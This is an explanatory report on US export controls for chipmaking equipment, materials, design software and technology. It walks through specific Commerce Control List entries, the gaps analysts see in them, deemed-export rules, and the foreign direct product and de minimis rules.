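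Paragraph 3B994.q.3 covers optical machines for 300 mm wafers that measure thin films or critical dimensions (the sizes that matter most to a circuit) and contain software designed for measuring non-planar transistors. The machine shines light on a repeating structure and records how much light the structure reflects at each wavelength. The software calculates what different shapes would reflect and selects the shape that best matches the measurement. This method is fast and doesn't damage the wafer, but its accuracy depends on how well the software models the structure.

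The software condition could make q.3 easy to avoid. A toolmaker could sell the same hardware with software for planar transistors only, and the machine would probably fall under 3B992. The buyer would then have to obtain or write the missing software.

The controls have a larger gap for critical-dimension scanning electron microscopes (CD-SEMs), which fabs use to measure line widths. They aren't optical, so q.3 doesn't apply, and q.1 covers only equipment for defects. A CD-SEM seems to fall under 3B992.b.2.b, which covers line-width measurement with a resolution of 1 micrometre or finer. Despite their importance to advanced fabs, the best CD-SEMs would then be in the same lightly controlled paragraph as much cruder machines.

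### EUV masks and chip imaging

Inspection is even more important for masks, because a scanner copies a mask defect into every field it prints. If the mask contains a single large AI chip, one serious defect can ruin every chip on every wafer. EUV masks are especially hard to inspect because a flaw may lie beneath the reflective layers. 3B002.c covers equipment designed to inspect EUV mask blanks and patterned EUV masks. Comparable machines for DUV masks fall under the lightly controlled 3B991.b.2.e, even though DUV multipatterning requires more masks for each layer.

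The rest of 3B002 covers testers for certain microwave transistors and circuits, which are used in radar and communications and have little to do with AI chips. These paragraphs of 3B002 follow the Wassenaar list. The trade association SEMI (2026) calls that list's controls on chip tools "highly-targeted".

Entry 3B903 covers a type of scanning electron microscope that is more useful for copying a chip's design than for making chips. To copy a design, an engineer removes one layer of the chip at a time, photographs each layer in small sections, and joins the images to reconstruct the circuit. The entry includes microscopes designed for this process, known as "chip design recovery", but excludes any that accept the sealed wafer carriers used in production.

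A microscope must meet seven conditions to fall under 3B903. These include positioning the stage to better than 30 nm, joining images with less than 50 nm of stitching overlap, and storing images of more than 200 million pixels. At 5 nm per pixel, an image of that size covers about 0.005 mm², so photographing one layer of an 800 mm² chip takes about 160,000 images. Accurate positioning matters because misaligned images may lead an engineer to connect the wrong wires.

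The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) added this entry and gave it the same worldwide licence requirement as EUV masks, one of the strictest for any equipment in this group. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for China.

### Why electrical testers are lightly controlled

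Fabs test chips on the wafer through fine needles, and the chips go through another test after packaging. The first test is particularly valuable for HBM. If 95% of memory dies work and a manufacturer stacks eight of them without testing, only 66% of the stacks will contain eight good dies. Testing the dies before stacking lets the manufacturer discard the bad ones. An AI processor often shares a package with several HBM stacks, so one bad stack can waste the processor and all the other memory.

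Despite this, 3B992 is the strictest entry that covers most testers. Paragraph 3B992.b.4.b covers chip testers that operate above 20 MHz, a limit that modern testers for AI processors exceed many times over. But BIS controls the whole entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the classification alone doesn't require a licence for sales to an ordinary Chinese buyer. Paragraph 3B992.b.4.b also doesn't cover HBM testers, because a note in the eCFR exempts equipment specially designed for testing memories. The needle-based wafer probers fall under 3B992.b.3, which has the same light controls. The main exception is 3B904, which covers probers that work at or below 4.5 kelvin (about −269 °C) and has a worldwide licence requirement. BIS treats these probers as quantum-computing equipment.

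BIS doesn't explain in its December 2024 preamble why it added no controls on ordinary testers. The most likely reason is that they are general-purpose machines. A company can switch a tester from car chips to AI processors by changing the program and the board that connects to the chip, so a threshold on speed or the number of connections would affect many harmless uses. Testers also don't enable a fab to make smaller transistors. But a shortage of testers would reduce the number of AI chips a company could confidently sell, so controlling testers could have some effect on volume.

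BIS is stricter about exports that help China make its own testers. Since December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to China if they know it is for developing or producing equipment in 3B992, 3B993, 3B994 or 3B903. An American company may therefore be able to sell a finished tester to a Chinese packaging firm without a licence, but need one to sell a listed component to a Chinese company building a rival tester.

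A temporary general licence relaxes this rule for some manufacturers in China that make parts or equipment for companies based in the United States or partner countries. It covers 3B992 items, among others. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 31 December 2026 to avoid disrupting supply chains.

The rules for ordinary testers seem not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The eCFR thresholds in 3B992, 3B993.q and 3B994.q match those in the December 2024 rule, and BIS's January 2025 rule on AI chips did not change the controls on test machines. The wider heading of 3B993 and a matching change to 3B994 extend the controls to parts for advanced inspection machines. The AI Action Plan's proposal on sub-systems could extend them further, but it is not specific to testers.

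### Who makes the equipment

KLA, an American company, has more than half of the world market for inspection and metrology tools, and is especially strong in optical inspection and overlay. It earned around two-fifths of its revenue from China in the year to June 2024. Hitachi High-Tech, a Japanese company, leads in CD-SEMs and also makes inspection machines. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States sell most of the world's advanced chip testers. Advantest is larger than Teradyne and stronger in testers for AI processors and HBM.

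| Equipment | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Optical wafer inspection | KLA, Applied Materials (US), Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse |
| Electron-beam inspection | Applied Materials, ASML (Netherlands), KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Dongfang Jingyuan, Jingce |
| CD-SEM | Hitachi High-Tech, Applied Materials | Dongfang Jingyuan |
| Overlay measurement | KLA, ASML | Skyverse |
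| Optical film and shape measurement | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Nova (Israel) | Jingce, Skyverse |
| EUV mask inspection | Lasertec (Japan), KLA | No established supplier |
| Chip testers | Advantest, Teradyne | Huafeng, Changchuan |

Chinese inspection machines are generally used for less demanding work than the best foreign ones. Inspection is difficult for new companies because customers judge a machine partly by how many defects it misses and how many false alarms it raises, and a supplier needs access to many production wafers to improve either figure.

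Japan's cooperation matters because Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec and Advantest are Japanese suppliers. Inspection equipment is among the 23 categories of chipmaking tool for which Japan has required export licenses since July 2023, according to the market research firm TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its own controls in April 2025. A joint American and Japanese control on testers would cover both leading suppliers, so a lack of market power probably isn't what has held BIS back.

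## Materials, software and technology (groups C, D and E)

The materials entries in group 3C have little effect on AI chips, because they mostly cover materials for chips used in radar, communications and quantum computers. The software entries in 3D matter more, because American companies dominate chip-design software. The technology entries in 3E are broad but hard to enforce, because engineers can take knowledge abroad in their heads.

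### Compound semiconductors

Processors and memory chips use silicon. Radar transmitters, lasers and some power electronics work better with compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which combine two or more elements. Most of the older 3C entries cover these or similar specialised materials.

| Entry | Material | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 3C001 | Wafers with several crystal layers of silicon, germanium, silicon carbide, gallium or indium compounds, gallium oxide or diamond, grown on a different material | Fast transistors for radio and radar |
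| 3C003 | Metal-organic compounds of aluminium, gallium or indium, and similar compounds of arsenic, antimony or phosphorus | Ingredients for growing the layers |
| 3C004 | Hydrides of phosphorus, arsenic or antimony | Ingredients for growing and doping |
| 3C005 | Silicon carbide, gallium nitride, aluminium nitride, gallium oxide or diamond with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres | Insulating bases for high-frequency chips |
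| 3C006 | 3C005 wafers with at least one added crystal layer | The same |

An exporter needs a licence to send any of these to China. To grow gallium arsenide, a manufacturer passes a metal-organic compound and a hydride over a hot wafer:

Ga(CH₃)₃ + AsH₃ → GaAs + 3CH₄

The gallium and arsenic become part of the crystal, and the methane leaves as waste gas. Impurities in the ingredients can end up in the crystal, so 3C003 and 3C004 apply only above 99.999% purity. The heading of 3C004 covers hydrides "even diluted" in hydrogen or an inert gas, but a note in the eCFR exempts mixtures that contain 20% or more hydrogen or inert gas. Pure arsine is therefore controlled, but a mixture of 10% arsine in hydrogen isn't.

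Another note exempts many wafers that have a positively doped layer of gallium nitride or a similar compound, unless that layer lies between two negatively doped ones. This probably excludes wafers for LED lighting from 3C001, but not those for a type of fast transistor. The resistivity threshold in 3C005 similarly excludes the silicon carbide wafers used for power chips in electric cars, because those wafers have to conduct electricity.

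### Why ordinary silicon wafers are free to go

No 3C entry covers plain polished silicon wafers or most of the cleaning fluids, polishing slurries and metals that fabs use, probably because older and advanced fabs both need these materials. A 300 mm wafer suits a 28 nm process about as well as a 7 nm one, and the largest suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, are Japanese. A control would therefore disrupt trade in older chips and do little to stop Chinese fabs from finding wafers elsewhere. A separate end-use rule can still require a licence for such materials if they are subject to US law and going to an advanced fab in China.

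Entry 3E004 controls technology for slicing, grinding and polishing 300 mm wafers so that the surface varies by no more than 20 nm within any area of 26 by 8 mm. The 26 mm side matches the width of a scanner's exposure field. Flatness matters because an immersion scanner keeps its image sharp over a depth of only about 100 nm, and a variation of 20 nm uses up a fifth of that.

### Photoresist

BIS classifies photoresist mainly by the wavelength that the manufacturer optimised it for.

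| Photoresist | Entry | Licence for China because of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Positive resist for 370 to 193 nm, which includes most DUV resist | 3C992 | None |
| Positive resist for wavelengths below 193 nm, down to 15 nm | 3C002.a.1 | All buyers |
| Resist for wavelengths between 15 and 1 nm, which includes EUV | 3C002.a.2 | All buyers |
| Highly sensitive resist for electron or ion beams | 3C002.b | All buyers |
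| Resist for surface imaging | 3C002.d | All buyers |
| Resist for the nanoimprint machines in 3B001.f.2 | 3C002.e | All buyers |

In a positive resist, the developer washes away the parts exposed to light. Paragraph a.1 is largely outdated, because toolmakers planned 157 nm scanners but dropped them in the 2000s when immersion turned out to work better.

The electron-beam threshold is also poorly suited to advanced work. It covers resists that need no more than 0.01 microcoulombs of charge per square millimetre. Resists for very fine patterns typically need at least ten times as much, because a pattern written with few electrons has ragged edges. The paragraph therefore covers fast resists but probably misses many of the slower, sharper ones that modern mask makers use.

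The Japanese companies JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm supply most of the world's EUV resist. JSR owns Inpria, an American company that makes metal-based EUV resists. DuPont's former electronics business in the United States and Dongjin Semichem in South Korea are smaller suppliers. Lam Research sells equipment for depositing resist as a dry film.

Japan has used this position before. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime labour, it began requiring individual licences to export EUV resist and two other chip materials there. Samsung kept its production lines running, partly with resist from a JSR joint venture in Belgium, and Korean companies developed their own resist. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that cutting off resist can give a determined buyer time and reason to replace it, though Samsung had friendly suppliers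 and Chinese fabs might not.

Chinese fabs don't have EUV scanners, so they mainly need good resist for immersion machines, and that resist falls under the lightly controlled 3C992. The United States couldn't do much alone to restrict the supply of this resist, because the same Japanese companies dominate that market too.

### Materials for quantum computers

Some experimental quantum computers store information in the spin of single electrons in silicon or germanium. Most silicon atoms have nonmagnetic nuclei, but the nuclei of the isotope silicon-29 are magnetic and disturb nearby electrons. Germanium-73 causes the same problem. Suppliers therefore sell purified silicon and germanium with almost none of these isotopes.

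In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added three entries for isotopically purified silicon and germanium. Entry 3C907 covers wafers with a purified crystal layer, 3C908 covers the gases used to grow one, and 3C909 covers solid silicon, germanium and their oxides. All three apply only when the unwanted isotope makes up less than 0.08% of the element. Natural silicon contains about 4.7% silicon-29, roughly 60 times the limit, so the entries don't cover ordinary silicon wafers. BIS expects the entries to be easy to apply because suppliers already ship the material with a certificate of its isotopic composition.

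Exporting these materials to any country requires a licence, unless the exception for countries with equivalent controls applies. BIS presumes it will deny applications for China. The entries don't affect AI chips, which don't benefit from isotopic purity.

### Software that makes or runs a tool

Which software entry applies depends on what the program is for. A program a toolmaker uses to simulate the plasma in a new etcher is for "development", and one it uses to calibrate finished machines at its factory is for "production". The program inside the etcher that opens its valves and runs each recipe is for "use".

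| Entry | Software | Licence for China because of classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3D001 | To develop or produce older items in 3B001 and 3B002, and certain chips | All buyers |
| 3D002 | To use tools in 3B001.a to 3B001.f, and 3B002 | All buyers |
| 3D003 | To prepare patterns for EUV masks | All buyers |
| 3D006 | To design gate-all-around chips | All buyers |
| 3D901, 3D907 | To make certain electron microscopes and quantum equipment; to reconstruct a chip's design from microscope images | All buyers |
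| 3D991 | To develop, produce or use ordinary chips and tools | None |
| 3D992 | To develop or produce the advanced-node tools in 3B001; to design packages with several dies | All buyers |
| 3D993 | To develop or produce 3B993 tools; to design for multipatterning; to prepare patterns for DUV masks | Footnote 5 entities |
| 3D994 | To develop or produce 3B994 tools | Footnote 5 entities |

Most of the remaining software entries in Category 3 concern missiles, nuclear equipment, military electronics and police equipment.

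No entry in the table seems to cover the operating software for ASML's NXT:1980Di scanner, though 3D991 covers the software for a cruder scanner. 3D993 and 3D994 cover software for developing or producing a tool but not for using one, and 3D991 covers use only for the ordinary tools in 3B991 and 3B992. BIS probably didn't intend this gap. When it moved the NXT:1980Di from 3B001 to 3B993 in December 2024, it also took the scanner's operating software out of 3D002.

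BIS has been more careful about software that improves a scanner. Paragraph 3D993.d covers programs that raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1%, the same limit as for hardware upgrades. The current list also has two paragraphs on immersion scanners that BIS didn't discuss in its December 2024 preamble. Paragraph 3D992.c covers software that reduces overlay to 1.5 nm or less, and 3D993.e covers software that reduces it to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Both paragraphs seem aimed at the loophole that Graphien described, in which a company later removes a software limit on a scanner's overlay.

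The wording may defeat that aim. Both paragraphs cover only software that reduces the minimum resolvable feature size as well as the overlay. But BIS's formula for feature size depends only on the scanner's wavelength and numerical aperture, which a software update can't change, so the paragraphs, read literally, cover no software. BIS presumably means the smallest feature the scanner can print in practice, but it would need to say so. Paragraph 3B001.f.6, which covers the matching hardware, has the same problem.

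### Preparing patterns for the mask

If a mask copies the chip's design exactly, diffraction rounds off corners, shortens lines, and makes crowded lines print at a different width from isolated ones. Computational lithography simulates how the scanner and photoresist will behave and changes the mask to compensate.

In optical proximity correction, the software adjusts the edges of each shape, for example by adding small blocks at the corners. It simulates the printed result, compares it with the design, and repeats until the two match. Inverse lithography starts from the desired image and calculates the mask that would produce it. This mask often looks nothing like the circuit. The software also searches for "hotspots", places where a small error in focus or exposure would break a wire or join two together. An advanced chip has billions of shapes, so these calculations can occupy thousands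 of processors for days.

Multipatterning also requires dividing one layer between masks. Suppose a scanner can't print two holes less than 76 nm apart in one exposure, and a design has three holes, each 60 nm from the other two. Each hole has to be on a different mask, so the fab needs a third mask unless the designer moves a hole. Design software can avoid such conflicts, and other software finds the ones that remain.

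Until December 2024, the list covered computational lithography software only for EUV, under 3D003. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls because the DUV versions can bring the smallest printed features below 40 nm and handle the complicated pattern splitting that multipatterning requires. Paragraph 3D993.b now covers design software for multipatterning, and 3D993.c covers computational lithography software for DUV masks.

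Paragraph 3D993.c has no limit on feature size, so it covers software for 90 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones. BIS can use such broad wording because the classification requires a licence only for Footnote 5 entities. A more serious limit is that Chinese fabs already have years of experience with this software, and restricting newer copies doesn't disable older ones. The main suppliers, Synopsys, Siemens EDA and ASML's Brion division, all develop much of the software in the United States. Dongfang Jingyuan is among the Chinese companies developing their own.

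### Designing the chip

Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns an engineer's description of a chip into a layout. The description, written at what is called the register transfer level, specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements. The software converts it into logic gates, places and connects them, and checks that signals arrive on time and that the chip doesn't use too much power. The result is a file, often in the GDSII format, that describes every shape on every layer.

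BIS created entry 3D006 in August 2022 after a Wassenaar decision. The entry covers software specially designed for gate-all-around chips if it either converts a description into a layout or optimises power or timing. Designers of FinFET chips, which include most AI chips made so far, can use software that falls outside this entry.

Paragraph 3D992.b is more relevant to AI chips because it covers software for combining several dies in one package, such as an AI processor with HBM beside it. In the preamble, BIS describes software that supports complex 3D floor plans and simulates signal loss and electromagnetic interference. The regulation sets a much lower threshold, covering software that does floor planning and can design or simulate the die and package together. The control applies to all Chinese buyers, so it could affect a company designing a multi-die car chip as well as one designing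 an AI processor.

Chip design software is one of the stronger points of American control. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (German-owned but based in Oregon) hold most of the world market. Chinese rivals such as Empyrean sell good products for some steps, but a designer of advanced processors would struggle to replace the whole set of tools. However, software is easier to copy than a scanner, and users of pirated versions bypass export licensing, though they lose technical support and updates for new manufacturing processes.

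### Software keys

EDA companies usually sell access for a fixed period. The customer installs the program, and a software key (a code from the supplier) lets it run until that period ends. The key contains no design software, so it was possible to argue that sending one wasn't an export of anything controlled.

Since December 2024, BIS has classified a key that unlocks software the same way as the software itself, so the key needs a licence if the software does. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the corresponding software code, so a key for a 5A992 device falls under 5D992. The rule covers renewals as well as first-time access.

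Suppose a Chinese fab buys ordinary design software, classified as 3D991, with a key that lasts one year. BIS later puts the fab on the Entity List and requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR.

| Event | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| January: the fab buys the software and gets its first key | No |
| June: BIS lists the fab, whose key is still valid | No, unless the supplier sends something new |
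| The following January: the fab asks for a renewal key | Yes, even though it already has the software |
| BIS licenses the software, and the fab needs another key | No, as long as the licence is valid and doesn't exclude keys |
| The fab asks for an upgraded version | Yes, because the earlier licence doesn't cover upgrades |

The fab can use the software until its first key expires, so a listing takes effect gradually. A customer with a permanent key wouldn't need a renewal. Under the rule, how quickly a control takes effect therefore depends partly on suppliers' business models.

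Some machines and programs have dormant features that a customer can pay to unlock later, and a new feature can move an item into a stricter entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded keys that unlock such features from the clarification, leaving them under existing policies that vary by category. A key that unlocks better overlay on a scanner the customer already uses would probably fall into this group.

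### The design-software restrictions of 2025

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that restricted their sales to China. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. According to Cadence, its letter covered items in 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the sale was in China, or was a Chinese military end user elsewhere. These entries carry the lightest controls, so the letters restricted ordinary design software that any unlisted Chinese company could previously buy without a licence.

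The companies stopped sales and cut off some support. Synopsys, which earned around a sixth of its revenue in China, withdrew its financial forecast. On 2 July, BIS rescinded the restrictions, and all three companies began restoring access.

The timing suggests that the restrictions were mainly a bargaining tool. The United States imposed them during a dispute over Chinese exports of rare earths, and lifted them after the two governments agreed on a framework in which China would approve more of those exports. The military value of design software had not changed in the meantime. In October 2025, President Trump threatened new controls on "any and all critical software", but dropped the idea after another truce.

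Five or six weeks was too short to show what a lasting ban would do, because chip projects take a year or more and customers with valid keys could keep working. Synopsys later said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt its sales. The episode also gave Chinese designers a reason to try domestic software, even though they got the American products back.

Permanent controls have been violated. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The university bought design tools under another name, and some of Cadence's staff in China knew who the customer was.

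### What "technology" means

In the EAR, "technology" means information, not equipment such as a scanner. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, the Pentagon agency that helps review export licences, reproduces the wording: information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can be a drawing, a formula, a manual, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

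Most of this information isn't controlled. The rule, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, limits the controls to technology that is "required" for a listed item. Under the EAR, this means the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For an etcher in 3B001.c.1.c, the design of a chuck with 20 separately controlled heaters would qualify, but a drawing of the machine's outer panels wouldn't, even though the toolmaker needs it to build the machine.

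The main entries for chipmaking tools mirror the software ones:

- 3E001 covers technology to develop or produce the older items in 3B001 and 3B002, the materials in 3C001 to 3C006, and various chips.
- 3E992 covers technology to develop or produce the advanced-node tools in 3B001, along with equipment for inspecting EUV masks.
- 3E993 and 3E994 do the same for the tools in 3B993 and 3B994. 3E993 also covers technology for speeding up scanners.
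- 3E991 covers technology to develop, produce or use ordinary tools, and has the lightest controls.

Entry 3E901 covers technology for certain electron microscopes and quantum items, including purified silicon and germanium. Entry 3E002 covers certain processor cores, and 3E003 covers special devices and wafers, such as superconducting electronics and silicon carbide wafers.

### Deemed exports

A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, meaning anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. For example, if an American toolmaker explains a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California office, that counts as an export to China. A deemed re-export is the same kind of release in a third country, such as when a Dutch company shares American technology with a Chinese employee.

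BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

The chip industry employs many foreign engineers, and BIS has made large exceptions for them. The table shows how the rules apply to a Chinese citizen without a green card who joins an American company in 2026.

| Technology the engineer needs | Entry | Deemed-export licence? |
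|---|---|---|
| How to build ordinary tools | 3E991 | No |
| How to build EUV scanners or advanced etchers | 3E992 | No |
| How to make EUV mask blanks | 3E001 | Yes |
| How to make gate-all-around transistors | 3E905 | Yes |
| How to make purified silicon for quantum computers | 3E901 | No, but the employer must report to BIS |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. BIS exempts deemed exports from the China-specific controls on advanced tools, but the technology for EUV mask blanks is still controlled under the older 3E001, which has no such exemption. The engineer could therefore work on the scanner without a licence but would need one to work on the blanks for its masks.

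The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends its exceptions by pointing out that companies already guard this information with access limits, vetting and confidentiality agreements, because it is valuable to them. On quantum technology, it adds that more than half of the relevant US degrees go to temporary residents. Employers must file annual reports on the quantum staff covered by the exception and tell BIS within 30 days if one of them leaves. Losing these workers might hurt American companies more than the extra secrecy would hurt Chinese ones, though BIS gives no estimate of how much technology leaks this way.

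### The gate-all-around entry

Most of group E covers knowledge about making tools, but entry 3E905, which BIS added in September 2024, covers knowledge about using them to make gate-all-around transistors. This includes "process recipes", the settings for a particular step, such as the gases, pressure, temperature and timing of an etch.

A fab that has bought the right machines still has to tune hundreds of steps to work together, and a setting that improves one step can spoil another. A rival with the fab's recipes could skip much of that trial and error, although it would still have to adjust them to its own machines.

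The entry applies only to work at a wafer fab. It does not cover chip layouts, EDA software or the vertical gate-all-around cells in 3D flash memory. It also generally excludes process design kits, which give chip designers the rules of a fab's process, unless the kits contain certain controlled libraries.

An exporter needs a licence for every destination, unless an exception applies. BIS presumes approval for a group of close partners and denial for China. To avoid interrupting existing projects, it issued a general licence for work begun by 6 September 2024 with partners in allied countries. This licence also lets companies keep sharing the technology, including future versions, with Chinese employees they already had on that date.

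FinFETs have no equivalent entry. Chinese fabs already make them, and much of the relevant knowledge has spread through the industry, so BIS probably saw more to gain from protecting the next generation.

### Where the technology controls stop

#### Published research

The EAR don't apply to published information or the results of "fundamental research", terms that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) set out when it revised its definitions. If researchers intend to publish their work and are free to do so, a professor can tell a conference in Shanghai about a new way to etch silicon germanium, and Chinese students can work on the project at an American university.

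The exemption does not cover confidential designs that a toolmaker gives the professor, or a detail that the professor leaves out of the paper and later passes on in a private email. Companies publish many papers about gate-all-around transistors but normally leave out the full recipes, which are the part a competitor would most want.

#### An engineer who changes employer

A Chinese citizen who joined an American chipmaker in 2022 can keep working on gate-all-around recipes under the general licence. It is less clear whether the licence would still cover her if she moved to another American company in 2026. The preamble covers people "already employed by entities" in September 2024, which doesn't plainly require them to stay with the same one. But BIS's aim was to protect existing work, so a careful new employer would ask BIS or apply for a licence. She wouldn't need a licence if she got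 a green card before moving.

If she moves to a fab in Shanghai, taking the job isn't in itself an export of technology, but telling her new colleagues the American company's recipes would be. She can still use general skills, such as knowing how to track down the cause of a defect, because they aren't specific to a controlled item. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of knowledge she is using. Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC and Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and experience of that kind is probably worth more than any single document. A separate rule restricts the help that US citizens and permanent residents can give to advanced Chinese fabs.

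#### A service manual

A manual for an advanced etcher is technology, since the definition mentions manuals, but it may not fit any entry. 3E992 covers technology for developing and producing the etcher, not for cleaning its chamber or replacing a worn part. 3E905 excludes tool maintenance, and 3E991 covers only the use of ordinary tools. If no entry applies, the manual would be EAR99.

Oddly, a manual for a much simpler etcher could fall under 3E991, though only if the manual is fairly complete. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has generally read this definition to require all six.

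If the manual also contains drawings that would let a Chinese company manufacture the chuck, those drawings could be controlled as production technology under 3E992. Instructions for changing the etcher's design could also be controlled, because DTSA reproduces a note that treats a modified design as a new item. A toolmaker could therefore send instructions for restoring a machine to its original condition but need a licence to send instructions for improving it.

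Whether the toolmaker can send the manual to a particular fab depends on the fab as well as the classification. If the fab makes advanced-node chips in China, the end-use rule covers even EAR99 items.

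## When American rules reach tools made abroad

US controls would be much weaker if Chinese fabs could freely buy Japanese and Dutch tools instead of American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in 2024 that Chinese companies of concern were still buying tools made abroad, and that many of those tools depended on American technology or on chips made with it.

The United States has responded by applying its law to some foreign-made tools and by persuading other governments to restrict their exports. The two approaches are linked, because US law exempts many sales from countries expected to impose their own controls on the tools.

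### US origin and US parts

A machine is "subject to the EAR" if US export rules apply to it. Whether its sale then needs a licence depends on the type of machine, the destination and the buyer.

The simplest case is a machine made in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers US-origin items wherever they are, along with anything passing through the United States. An etcher built in California is still subject to the regulations after ten years in a Taiwanese fab, so its owner may need a US licence to sell it to a fab in China.

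A foreign-made machine can be subject to the EAR because of its American parts. The de minimis rule sets how much US content it may hold before this happens:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the whole machine

Only American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination country count as controlled. The limit on their share of the product's value is 25% for most countries, including China, and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $10 million and contains $4 million of American parts, of which $1.5 million would need a licence for China. Its controlled share is 15%, so the ordinary rule doesn't cover it, even though 40% of its value is American.

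BIS has therefore set the limit at zero for many chipmaking tools. A single US-origin chip makes a foreign tool subject to the EAR in these cases:

- The tool is one of the advanced-node tools in 3B001, or inspects EUV masks, and is going to Macau or a D:5 country.
- The tool falls under most of the rest of group 3B and is going to a Footnote 5 entity, an organisation that BIS has listed and marked as tied to advanced-node production.

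The chip has to appear in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the Commerce Control List, but those categories include many ordinary chips, so this condition probably excludes few machines.

By August 2026, BIS had extended the zero limit for the rest of group 3B to some fabs it hasn't listed. The limit now also applies if the seller knows that a facility in Macau or a D:5 country will use the tool to make advanced logic or DRAM chips. The extension doesn't cover fabs that make advanced flash memory.

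A separate zero limit covers the less accurate immersion scanners in 3B993.f.1 when they are for making advanced logic chips. The limit doesn't apply if the exporting country has put the scanner on its own control list. The December 2024 text exempted any country that had "a commodity" on such a list, as almost every exporting country does, but the current text says "this commodity".

### The foreign direct product rules

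A foreign direct product rule can cover a machine with no American parts at all, because it depends on the technology and equipment used to make the machine. BIS has used rules of this kind against Huawei since 2020. In December 2024, it added two for chipmaking tools. Each lists certain tools, and a tool on the list is covered if it meets one of three conditions:

- The machine is the direct product of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR.
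- A plant outside the United States made the machine with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of US technology or software.
- The machine contains something made by a plant of that kind.

A direct product is the immediate result of using technology or software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Essential equipment includes testing machines.

The condition about contents reaches furthest. Suppose an American company designs an etcher, a Taiwanese fab uses it to make a chip that controls motors, and a Japanese toolmaker puts the chip in a cleaning machine. The cleaning machine meets the condition even if its maker has never dealt with an American company.

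A chip made in Texas wouldn't meet the same condition, because the plant that makes the chip has to be outside the United States. The zero de minimis limit instead covers tools that contain US-origin chips.

The two rules differ in the tools and sales they cover:

| | Rule based on destination | Rule based on Footnote 5 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Section of the EAR | 734.9(k) | 734.9(e)(3) |
| Tools | Advanced-node tools in 3B001; EUV mask inspection in 3B002.c | Most of the rest of group 3B, including 3B993, 3B994 and the ordinary tools in 3B991 and 3B992 |
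| Sales covered | The seller knows the tool is going to Macau or a D:5 country | The seller knows a Footnote 5 entity is involved |

In both cases, a seller "knows" something if it has reason to know it. A Footnote 5 entity is involved if it is a buyer, an intermediary or the final user. The rule also applies if the item will go into equipment that such an entity makes, buys or orders. A Korean company that sells a listed component to a toolmaker in Singapore may be covered if it knows that the finished machine is for a Footnote 5 fab.

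### Red Flag 26

A toolmaker often can't tell which machines a supplier used to make a chip. BIS dealt with this through Red Flag 26, part of its guidance on warning signs. If a foreign-made tool fits one of the relevant 3B descriptions and contains at least one chip, the seller has to assume the tool may be covered and resolve whether it is before going ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says supply-chain data showed that American tools, or tools derived from US technology, are common in chip plants. It concluded from this that one can presume any chip was made with at least one of them. It published no figures, but the conclusion is plausible because American companies are leading suppliers of several types of chipmaking tool.

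In theory, a seller could show that none of the chips in its machine were made with American equipment. It would have to trace every chip, including those in pumps, power supplies and computers from other companies. It would also have to check the equipment used to assemble, test and package each chip, because BIS counts those steps as part of making it. Testing on an American machine could disqualify a chip even if the fab that made it had no American equipment.

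Toolmakers can ask their suppliers for a certificate, but the model certificate described by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that an item would be subject to the EAR in certain future sales, so it is more useful for confirming that a part is covered than for showing that it isn't. The two rules probably reach nearly every complete chipmaking machine in the world. A simple part such as a ceramic ring or a lens contains no chip, however, so Red Flag 26 doesn't apply, and BIS would have to rely on how the part itself was made.

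### Which countries are exempt

BIS limits the effect of these wide-reaching rules by not requiring a licence under them for most sales from the 33 countries listed in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the EAR. These include Japan, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, including Germany and the Netherlands. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the list, *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024), still cites only the December 2024 rule as its source, so BIS has probably not changed the list since.

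The exemption doesn't cover companies whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Mattson, for example, has a factory in Germany but belongs to the Chinese company E-Town. It would need a US licence to ship a millisecond annealing machine classified under 3B993 from Germany to a Footnote 5 fab.

BIS justifies the exemption by saying that the 33 governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control important tools. But the exemption applies whether or not they use that authority, so a Dutch tool is exempt from the US licence requirement even if the Netherlands doesn't control it.

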